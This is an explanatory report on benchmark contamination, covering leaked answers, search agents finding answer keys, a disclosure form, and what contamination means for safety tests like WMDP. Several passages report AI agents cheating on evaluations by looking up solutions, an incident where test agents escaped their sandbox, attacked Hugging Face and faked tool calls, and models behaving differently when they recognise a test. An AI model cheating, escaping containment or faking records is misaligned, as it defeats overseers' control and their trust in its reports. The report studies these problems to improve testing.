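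These benchmarks are not school exams, but school exams are at least as repetitive. A new set of RACE-style questions would prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but the model could still benefit from practice on RACE's released training questions. Similarly, equal scores on GSM8k and GSM1k rule out much reliance on memorised answers, but the model may still have practised heavily on short arithmetic word problems.

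Such practice matters if a RACE score is supposed to represent general reading ability. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting the model's score on a second test from the same field, one where it scores well above chance. For RACE, that could be a new reading exam from another country, with different kinds of questions.

### Publishing questions that models cannot train on

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a way to publish a benchmark without its text. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at each layer. It can write an answer using only these lists and one more list for the last token, but ordinary training requires the tokens themselves. The benchmark's makers would therefore run each question through a chosen "anchor" model and publish the resulting numbers with the correct answers.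 Each tester would translate the numbers into a form that the model under test can use.

Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss several objections. Attackers have recovered text from such stored numbers, although this is harder with the attention design in many newer models. Outsiders cannot read the questions, so they cannot spot a bad distractor. Translation between models may introduce errors, so a low score could reflect the translation instead of the model.

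Storage is a smaller problem. If each question and its passage come to 450 tokens, and every 100,000 tokens take 50 gigabytes, a test set the size of RACE's would take about 1.1 terabytes. Heavy compression would reduce that to about 8 gigabytes.

A simpler attack, asking the anchor model to repeat a question, may be harder to prevent. If the stored numbers let the model answer the question, they may also let it repeat the text. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest withholding the anchor model's weights in sensitive cases, but then everyone depends on whoever holds them. The method also cannot protect RACE or MMLU, because their text is already public.

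### Removing memorised answers from the model

Sun and colleagues try to correct the model's answers and leave the test as it is. They train five versions of the model on the same data in different orders. The versions should agree on a question that the model can really answer, and vary more on a hard one that it has memorised. The spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the probability given to the correct answer, sets a multiplier:

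α = 1 − 2σ

A σ of 0.2 gives an α of 0.6, which reduces a probability of 0.9 for the correct answer to 0.54. The other options share the remainder in proportion to their original probabilities. Sun and colleagues also tried training the model towards these corrected probabilities.

On the leaked half of MMLU-Pro, the direct correction lowered Llama's accuracy from 60.6% to 43.7%, close to the clean model's 43.4%. But on questions the model had never seen, it also lowered accuracy, from 42.2% to 30.0%. The method can only lower the probability of correct answers, so it also penalises correct answers that did not come from leaked data if the five versions disagree on them. Over both halves, the corrected model would score about 37%, compared with about 43% for the model without leaked answers.

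Applying the correction only to questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.5 distorted the score on unseen questions less (36.4%), but left the score on the leaked half at 51.7%. An outside tester would also need the developer to release several versions of the model, which Sun and colleagues recognise as a major limitation.

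## Running the test and reporting its contamination status

A model that has never trained on an exam question can still find the answer during the test if the tester lets it search the web. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat run-time lookup as a property of a single run, with a particular model, set of tools and date. A benchmark's makers cannot vouch for other people's later runs, so each tester has to control lookups and report how they did so.

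### How often search agents find the answers

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They logged the address of every page the agents retrieved and flagged a question if an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. They flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA and about 1% in SimpleQA.

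The check misses copies on every other website. It can also raise false alarms. For Humanity's Last Exam, it looks for the letters "hle" anywhere in the address, so a dataset with "athletes" in its address would match. But some of the lookups in the logs were real. In one, an agent found the answer in a copy that a user had uploaded and gave that answer instead of the one it had calculated.

Flagged questions might be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, lookups on Hugging Face added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (3.4% of questions × 15 points). These rates may not apply to other agents. Those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read its dataset previews.

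*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied medical tests, most built from real or imitation exam questions. Students share such questions on flashcard and homework sites, which a search limited to Hugging Face would miss. The team ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every search and page visit. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the retrieved text and flagged it only if it contained both the exact question and the correct answer. When people checked 160 questions from one test, they found that DeepSeek had caught 83% of the leaks and had no false positives.

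The table is calculated from the team's published counts. The last column is the score on all questions minus the score on those whose answers the agent did not find.

| Test | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy when found | Accuracy otherwise | Difference in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 2,089 | 24.3% | 94.9% | 84.7% | 2.5 points |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 97.6% | 94.4% | 0.2 |
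| Medbullets (practice questions) | 298 | 3.0% | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0.4 |
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91.1% | 0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 23.3% | 1.5 |
| MedXpertQA (licensing and specialist exams) | 2,450 | 0.9% | 73.9% | 40.3% | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, based on Humanity's Last Exam. The estimate seems to rest on a comparison with questions for which no search result had a suspicious address. But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, and leaving those out lowers the score by 1.5 points. A suspicious address is poor evidence of a leak, because the team's list of patterns includes ordinary words such as "test" and "question". On MedXpertQA, the patterns matched 994 questions, but the agent found the answers to only 23.

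Even on MedMCQA, leaked answers probably explain only part of the agent's gain from searching. Its score rose 14.9 points, from 72.5% without search to 87.3% with it. If the agent would also have answered 72.5% of the leaked questions correctly without searching, finding their answers would account for about 5.4 points of the gain. The remaining 9.5 would come from other pages, some of which may contain leaks that the second model missed.

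Lookups can be common and still hardly change a score. On 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages that gave both the question and its answer for 60. It scored 97% without search, which left only three wrong answers for lookups to correct, and 99% with search.

Government testers have found much lower rates on other kinds of test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a search of past test records for solutions that agents had looked up. Agents had done this in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software faults. The answer to an exam question is much easier to look up than a solution to either kind of task, since the agent needs only one page and the letter of the correct option.

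### Controls and their costs

For a test like RACE, the simplest control is to disconnect the network, since the passage contains everything needed to answer. The tester should also check the files the model can access, because an answer can leak without a network. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution in a configuration file accidentally left in the test environment.

The choice is harder when search is part of the ability being measured. A doctor may reasonably consult a treatment guideline, and a test of a medical research agent should let the agent do the same. The tester then needs a way to allow access to guidelines while blocking answer keys.

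| Control | What it blocks | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No network | All web lookups | Also prevents legitimate research |
| Block listed sites | Known copies | Leaves copies on other sites |
| Allow only listed sites | Most copies | Excludes useful sources; fails if the test came from an allowed site |
| Search only older pages | Copies made after the benchmark's release | Leaves exam questions that were already online |
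| Search a fixed collection of pages | Copies removed from the collection | Takes work to build and clean; does not test live search |

Han and colleagues tried several of these on whole benchmarks. Search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's deep research agent on Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking Hugging Face reduced that gain only slightly. Restricting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release reduced it more, which suggests that later pages, possibly including copies of the benchmark, had helped. GPQA scores barely changed under any setting.

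A date limit works poorly for exam benchmarks because their questions can be online before the benchmark exists, as RACE's were on Chinese websites. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam were mostly new, so copies should date from after its release. Date filters are also unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that they do not block later pages well enough for forecasting tests, and recommend stronger safeguards or a frozen, dated copy of the web.

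Limiting a search agent to a list of allowed sites prevents it from finding leaked answers only if the test was not built from those sites. Valyu, an agent that appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers for the 100 MedQA questions but many for PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

CAISI runs coding tests offline but lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Running the hacking tests offline too would understate what a model can do in real use.

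Someone should review the record of each run, including its searches, pages and tool calls, whatever the network setting. Cheating can be too rare for spot checks to catch, so CAISI has several models read every record and has people check what the models flag. The reviewing models did better when they were also given the intended solution. Wang and colleagues spent $221, or about three cents per question, on the model that judged the records, compared with $384 on running Tongyi Deep Research on all 6,803 questions. Running the test can cost far more with other agents. Gemini Deep Research cost $200 for at most 200 questions. Commercial agents return only a summary and a list of pages, so a reviewer cannot see the full search.

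If reviewers find lookups, the tester can block the source and rerun the affected questions. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. Anthropic also found that some commercial sites had turned earlier agents' search queries into permanent web addresses, so a test run can leave traces that later agents may find.

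Telling the model not to look up answers is a weaker measure. CAISI recommends clear rules in the prompt, backed by a review that marks violations as failures. Angulo and colleagues do not count the instruction itself as a control, because it works only if the model obeys.

Network isolation can also fail, though so far this concerns highly capable agents with tools, not models that pick one of four options. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test, run with some safeguards deliberately switched off, escaped through a shared store of software packages and attacked Hugging Face. Outside investigators cited by Angulo and colleagues estimated that the agents had deliberately faked tool calls in over 7% of the records examined. Testers of such agents need monitoring outside the test environment as well as the agents' own records.

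### A form with four fields

Readers cannot judge any of this unless the tester publishes it. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading other testers' records. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany each score.

An average score can hide poor performance on one group of items, so the tester also scores groups separately. The tester names each group, states who defined it and when, and gives its number of items and its score with an uncertainty interval. It would be useful to score items flagged for contamination separately from clean ones.

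The **effort and prompting allowed** field covers the software that presents the questions, its version, the budget (such as a limit on tokens or time), the number of attempts, and how the tester turned several attempts into one answer. A score from five tries per question is not comparable with a score from one. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, the tester should call it a lower bound.

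**Contamination controls.** The tester marks each of the five routes as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. Run-time lookup counts as controlled only if the tester has dealt with every channel open to the model, including files in the test environment, the web and escape from that environment.

Under "Regeneration", the tester states whether anyone can produce new questions by a published procedure. Such a procedure can supply replacements when copies of the original questions spread and make them less trustworthy.

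"Unknown" is a valid entry because an outside tester often has no way to inspect the training data. Requiring a firm answer would encourage guesses. The tester should add one of three reasons: nobody could verify the status, nobody checked, or the developer knows but keeps it confidential. The reason matters to readers because "nobody checked" means the tester left out a check that was possible.

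The form can be hard to fill in correctly. Angulo and colleagues print a sample record that marks run-time lookup as controlled, with the network off and the records reviewed but no monitoring for escapes. They point out that by their own rule the entry should be "unknown". The form also relies on the honesty of the people filling it in, because its software can flag an entry that lacks evidence but cannot verify that a claim is true.

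### The audit of 41 documents

To see how much testers already disclose, Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders code 41 documents: developers' reports on their models (system cards), papers introducing benchmarks, and reports by independent testers. For each document, the coders took the first capability score in the main text and marked each item on the form as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable. Three documents dropped out, leaving 38.

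| Item on the form | Fully reported, all 38 documents | Fully reported, 12 system cards | At least mentioned, 12 system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups scored separately | 39% | 0% | 17% |
| Effort and prompting | 13% | 0% | 100% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Run-time lookup, where possible | 5% | 0% | 44% |
| Regeneration | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No document addressed all five routes. The 5% for run-time lookup is one document out of 21.

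These percentages are uncertain because the coders often disagreed. Across the eight items they coded, the median kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.21. When one coder later recoded some documents, agreement with the earlier codes was 0.84, so the low figure is not just due to one person's inconsistency.

Part of the problem is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of documents, but kappa was 0.00 because almost every code was "absent" and chance alone would produce about that much agreement. A measure less sensitive to this gave 0.89. By that measure, agreement was still poor for groups scored separately (0.43) and run-time lookup (0.50), so those disagreements were real.

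One of the researchers settled the disputed codes after the team had saved the agreement figures. Depending on how the disputes were settled, the 39% for separate groups could have been anywhere from 14% to 51%, and the 5% for run-time lookup anywhere from 0% to 45%. The finding that full disclosure is rare looks safer for derivative contamination, where the figure would be 0% however the disputes were settled.

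The disagreement also weakens the case for the form. If trained readers cannot agree whether run-time lookup applies to a test, two testers might fill in the same field differently. Angulo and colleagues have since replaced the vague wording with fixed rules, but nobody has tested those rules yet. Testers at least know how the run went, whereas the coders had to infer it from documents written for another purpose, but the audit did not measure how well testers would do.

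### GPT-4's exam table and later model reports

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was unusually detailed on one of the five routes. For each exam, it gave the share of questions that matched the training data, along with GPT-4's separate scores on matching and non-matching questions. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall, since the differences between the two scores were generally small and went in both directions.

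That conclusion does not follow directly from the scores. Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* notes that GPT-4 did better on some exams after OpenAI removed the questions that matched its training data, and that those may have been the hardest ones. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* calls OpenAI's attempts to deal with contamination inadequate. Still, a reader could see which exams had the most overlap and set those scores aside.

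None of the 12 system cards in the audit reported an overlap check like OpenAI's for the score the coders examined, or anything comparable. Under the audit's rules, such a check would count as full reporting of direct contamination. The coders looked at one score per card and ignored controls that applied only to other tests, so the audit does not show that developers have stopped checking. One of Anthropic's system cards, for example, has a section of about four pages on removing test material from training data.

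Some later disclosures are more sophisticated than GPT-4's table but cover fewer tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted that some leakage was inevitable and chose a method for each benchmark, according to unofficial notes on the system card. Where it could write variants of equal difficulty, it could compare scores on the variants and the originals. On SWE-bench, it had a Claude model compare each solution with the official one and rate how likely the tested model was to have memorised it. This approach is more informative about contamination's effect on a particular score than a count of matching strings, but it does not produce one table with the same check for every exam.

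Developers can also choose an exam newer than the training data. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, up from 69.3% for the previous model. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) says that this rules out contamination, because students sat the exam after the training cut-off. If the stated cut-off is right, the model cannot have trained on that exam, but it may have trained on very similar older problems, and a model with web access could look up solutions posted after the exam.

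### An imagined record for RACE

The record below describes an imagined run with an invented model, settings and scores, but the question counts are from the real test. An independent tester has downloaded an open-weight model whose developer keeps its training data private, and runs it on an offline computer.

| Field | Imagined entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 91.9% ± 1.0 on 4,934 questions |
| Groups scored separately | Middle school: 94.0% ± 1.6 (1,436 questions). High school: 91.0% ± 1.3 (3,498 questions). RACE's makers defined the groups. Intervals allow for questions that share a passage |
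| Effort and prompting | Public test software, version recorded; passage, question and four options shown together; no worked examples; up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning; one attempt, scored as given |
| Direct contamination | Unknown (confidential): questions and answer keys have been public since at least 2017, and the developer does not release its training data |
| Derivative contamination | Unknown (not checked): the tester did not trace the passages to their original sources |
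| Temporal contamination | Not applicable: later events do not change the answers |
| Distributional contamination | Not controlled: RACE's 87,866 training questions are public, and the tester did not try altered passages |
| Run-time lookup | Not applicable: the model had no tools, files or network |
| Regeneration | None: a fixed set of questions, with no published procedure for producing new ones |

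The tester could improve two of these entries without the developer's help, though only the developer can settle the entry on direct contamination. Tracing a sample of passages would replace "not checked" with a finding. Changing names and details in a few hundred passages, then reporting the scores on the original and changed versions, would show whether the model depends on familiar patterns.

If the tester ran the same model again with web search, the new score would need its own record. That record would list run-time lookup as "not controlled", even if a reviewer found no lookups in the first hundred questions, because the model could still open an answer key on a later question.

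## What contaminated questions mean for safety tests

Developers also use multiple-choice tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Some tests measure qualities developers want, such as truthfulness, while others measure knowledge they worry about, such as how to make a weapon. Contamination usually raises scores on both kinds, so a model that recalls leaked answers looks safer than it is on a truthfulness test and more dangerous than it is on a weapons-knowledge test.

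### Three release decisions

The table uses imaginary figures to show how this can change a decision. In the first two rows, the model saw 45% of the questions with their answers and recalls 30% of those answers. The inflation formula gives the score it would have reached without having seen any answers. In the last row, the developer has trained the model to forget material related to the published questions, and the model now guesses on 40% of them.

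| Test | Rule set in advance | Measured | Corrected | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Release at 80% or above | 82% | 79.2% | Developer releases a model that should fail |
| Hazardous knowledge | Test further at 60% or above | 63% | 57.2% | Developer may run extra tests needlessly |
| Hazardous knowledge, after unlearning | Test further at 60% or above | 52% | 70% | Developer wrongly skips the extra tests |

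The corrected score in the last row is the model's accuracy on questions that the unlearning did not affect. Guessing on the other 40% gives an accuracy of 25%, so the overall score is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 70% = 52%.

All three decisions change because the scores are close to the thresholds. Correcting a measured truthfulness score of 90% would lower it only to 88.4%, and the model would still pass. Chance matters about as much as contamination, since on a test of 1,000 questions the score of 82% has a margin of error of 2.4 points and the correction for contamination is 2.8 points.

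Needless tests waste time and money, but skipping necessary ones is a worse error because it may put a dangerous model into use. A developer should therefore be cautious about using a contamination estimate to lower a hazard score below its threshold.

Such a correction is doubtful anyway, because a model that recalls hazardous facts still knows them. If it learned from a leaked question how a virus became more infectious, it can pass that fact on to a user. A high score is a false alarm if the model remembers only the letter of the correct option, or if it knows little beyond the published answers. The second case is possible because the questions cover only a small part of a large field.

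### TruthfulQA is widely copied but shows no clear inflation

TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions with questions its authors wrote themselves rather than took from exams, but the questions have spread about as widely as those in an exam benchmark. Balepur and colleagues flagged 47% of TruthfulQA's questions as being online, compared with 45% of MMLU's.

On MMLU, the ten models scored 10 points higher on flagged questions than on the others, but on TruthfulQA their average accuracy was 0.76 on flagged questions and 0.78 on the others. If the published margins of 0.02 are standard errors, the 95% interval for the TruthfulQA difference runs from −7.5 to +3.5 points. Even the top of that range would add only about 1.7 points to the overall score (47% × 3.5).

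This result does not rule out inflated scores, because models may have seen some of the unflagged questions too, and the flagged ones may be harder. But it gives no reason to subtract the table's assumed 2.8 points from a TruthfulQA score.

Balepur and colleagues also found that strong models could answer 83% of the TruthfulQA questions from the options alone. In most of those cases the models also worked out what the question was, which the team regards as harmless, leaving only 6% of questions as true shortcuts. However, the check cannot distinguish a model that guessed the question, which is easy when the options concern a familiar myth, from one that had memorised the item.

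TruthfulQA covers well-known myths, so even a score that contamination hasn't inflated is weak evidence about whether a model will be honest about other things, such as its own mistakes.

### How experts wrote and checked WMDP

Many developers measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. According to Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, they asked about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. Developers now usually report results on 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions.

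At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question contained sensitive information. These checks were for errors and sensitive information, not for whether a model has already seen the questions. The questions were new in 2024, so old exam papers could not have leaked them, but the questions and answers have been public ever since. The team drew on published papers for the biology questions, so a model may know the source without having seen the question, which does not count as contamination in a test of knowledge.

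According to the WMDP team, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps needed to make a weapon. Developers who use the test describe it similarly. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) calls it a measure of how well a model recalls hazardous knowledge, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that differences in chemistry scores do not establish that models differ in their practical ability to misuse chemicals.

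WMDP also has a private set that could help detect contamination, made up of 122 biology questions the team removed because they were too sensitive to publish. The team tested two open models on these questions, and both scored about the same as on the public ones. If a newer model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, memorisation would be a likely explanation. The comparison would detect only a large difference, since a score of about 75% on 122 questions has a margin of error of nearly 8 points.

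Some inflation of WMDP scores comes from clues in the answer options rather than from leaked questions. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their model trained on unfiltered text reached only about 50%. To measure knowledge better, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. A tester who finds a suspiciously high WMDP score should therefore check the score on this subset before blaming contamination.

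### When a leaked hazard test makes a model look safer

Some developers judge a new model against models that are already available. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does this for Meta's Code World Model, a programming model with public weights.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 |
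| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 |
| Code World Model | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 |

The new model scores no higher than the older ones, which suggests that releasing it adds little risk. But if the older models had memorised leaked answers and the new one had not, the comparison would make the new model look safer than it is.

Whether contamination matters to a comparison depends on the size of the gap between the scores. If only Llama had seen the questions, at the rates assumed earlier, its biology score without that exposure would be 84.3%, still 6 points above Code World Model's. In chemistry, Qwen3-Coder's lead of 1.3 points is too small to show a difference even without contamination.

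Refusals can distort the comparison too. The model gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions, or about seven, so its score may slightly understate its knowledge.

### Low scores after unlearning or filtering

Removing copies of a test from the training data makes the score more trustworthy, because the model can still learn the same facts from other text. The problem in the last row of the first table arises when a developer removes the facts themselves, and does so more thoroughly for facts the test covers than for other facts.

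Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to measure unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose certain knowledge. Their method changes the model's internal activations on hazardous text and is meant to leave them unchanged on ordinary text. It reduced the biology score of the open model Zephyr 7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The score on the 122 private questions fell by a similar amount, so the method had suppressed more than the published answers.

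Suppressed knowledge can return, however. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, another method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. Its effect soon disappeared when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, a low score just after unlearning may be a poor indication of what users can get from it.

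The effects of filtering the training data lasted longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. The strongest filter removed 8.4% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The resulting models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text.

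These low scores warrant caution because the filter's keywords came from the collection of papers behind WMDP's biology questions. The filter may therefore have removed the tested topics more thoroughly than other dangerous biology. Private questions written from different papers would show whether it did.

The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included. A low score without tools therefore understates what the same model could do with web search, although a person with a search engine could find the same papers.

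### AICrypto's two checks

Cryptography tests matter for security because cryptography skills can help someone break into a system. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built partly from university exams and online practice questions. Experts checked and rewrote all 135 multiple-choice questions, changing numbers and reordering options. The benchmark also has 30 proof problems and 150 hacking challenges, in which a model must exploit a flaw in an encryption program.

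The team searched DuckDuckGo for each multiple-choice question and compared it with the top ten results. The median overlap in five-word sequences was zero, and only 12 questions had an overlap above 0.3, so few close copies of the rewritten questions were easy to find. Models may still have seen the original questions, because rewriting removes the overlap that the search measures.

The check on the hacking challenges compared success rates directly. Official solutions were online for 85 of them.

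| Model | Solution online | No official solution online |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 67.7% |
| o3, high effort | 47.1% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.0% | 29.2% |

All 17 models did worse on the challenges with published solutions than on those without. (The paper's table gives DeepSeek-V3 the same rate on both groups, but its counts come to 10.6% with published solutions, 9 of 85, and 13.8% without, 9 of 65.) Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the results.

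The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Gemini's 20.6-point gap is too large to be chance, and published solutions should not make a challenge harder, so the two groups must differ in difficulty. If the challenges with solutions were even harder than the gap suggests, that difference could hide some inflation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 85.4% on the proof problems is better evidence of real ability, because a professor wrote those problems for courses and had never put them online.

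### Recognising a test without knowing its answers

A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it recalls none of the answers. It might then behave more carefully than usual, refuse more often or deliberately do badly. Angulo and colleagues leave this out of their five types of contamination because no information about the answer reaches the model.

A small experiment shows that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, but gave no help with it, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

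Developers do not always report how large this effect is. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how far to adjust their confidence in the results. Monitoring models in use could partly make up for this, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in pre-deployment tests that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

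These findings concern tests of behaviour and do not show that models adjust their answers on exam-style questions. But the distinction between recalling an answer and recognising a test still affects the choice of remedy. Newly written questions prevent a model from recalling old answers, although a new four-option question about pathogens still looks like a test. If a model recognises a leaked question as part of a benchmark, it could both recall the answer and adjust its response because it is being tested.

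### What developers report about chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests, refined with feedback from 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test addresses, how people wrote and graded it, how testers prompted the model, the results, the human or other baseline, and the conclusions. Each criterion earns full, half or no credit. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer can score well with a badly flawed test if the report lets readers see the flaws.

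One criterion covers which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. In one of the team's examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, because answering the questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of danger and leads to further tests.

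The STREAM checklist does not cover whether the model was trained on the test. A developer could therefore meet every criterion and still leave readers unable to judge contamination. The four-field form fills that gap and relies on STREAM for its field on effort and prompting.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria rather than 28, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, but no report met any of the other seven. None of the reports included an example question, full details of the prompting, or a description of what results would have changed the developer's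 conclusion.

Developers may leave out example questions because they fear contamination. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one question is much less risky than publishing the whole test, and that developers can black out sensitive details. Examples matter most for private tests. Readers of Anthropic's report, for instance, could not tell whether its private set of 33 questions on biological weapons required simple recall or careful planning.

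Missing details can also hide a real change in ability. OpenAI tested o3 on a virology test with one correct option per question, where it scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. When the test's makers asked for every correct option instead, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling.

The review covers only three reports, from companies that were among the more open. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so their counts may not apply to current reports.

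### How much exam-style scores should count

The main argument for using these scores is that a model that fails an easy test of the relevant facts probably cannot guide someone through the harder practical work. Multiple-choice tests are also cheap enough to run on every version of a model, and outsiders can repeat the public ones.

Sceptics reply that the strongest models no longer score low. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviews eight developers' practices and concludes that public tests of biological risk saturate quickly, and that it is unclear what this implies about the real danger. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* adds that companies usually do not explain why their results indicate safety, and that they fail to draw out their models' full abilities.

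The positions conflict less than they seem to. A low score on an uncontaminated test can still help rule out dangerous knowledge in a weak model, but a strong model usually scores too high for that even after a correction for contamination. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on WMDP's biology questions. Even if it had seen 45% of them and recalled every answer, it would have scored 75.3% without that exposure. That is well above a threshold of 60%, so the developer would need other evidence with or without the correction.

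Practical tasks set and checked by experts test whether a model can use what it knows. On AICrypto, o3 answered 97.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, beating the best human expert (94.1%), but it solved only 49.3% of the hacking challenges, compared with 81.2% for leading competitors. These figures are for 2025 models, but they show how far an exam score can overstate practical skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on a range of methods applied to more than 30 systems, in areas including biology, chemistry and computer security.

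Private questions guard against leaked answer keys, but there are often few of them. A score of 70% on 33 questions has a margin of error of about 16 points. Private questions that experts write from published research are also still subject to derivative contamination.

Trials with people come closest to measuring the danger itself. Researchers give some participants access to the model and others only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how well they perform a task. Memorised option letters don't help participants with the task, and any memorised fact that does help them is part of the risk. Anthropic ran a controlled trial of this kind for Claude 4, on acquiring and planning biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consider such trials valuable, but less so if outsiders cannot examine the method.
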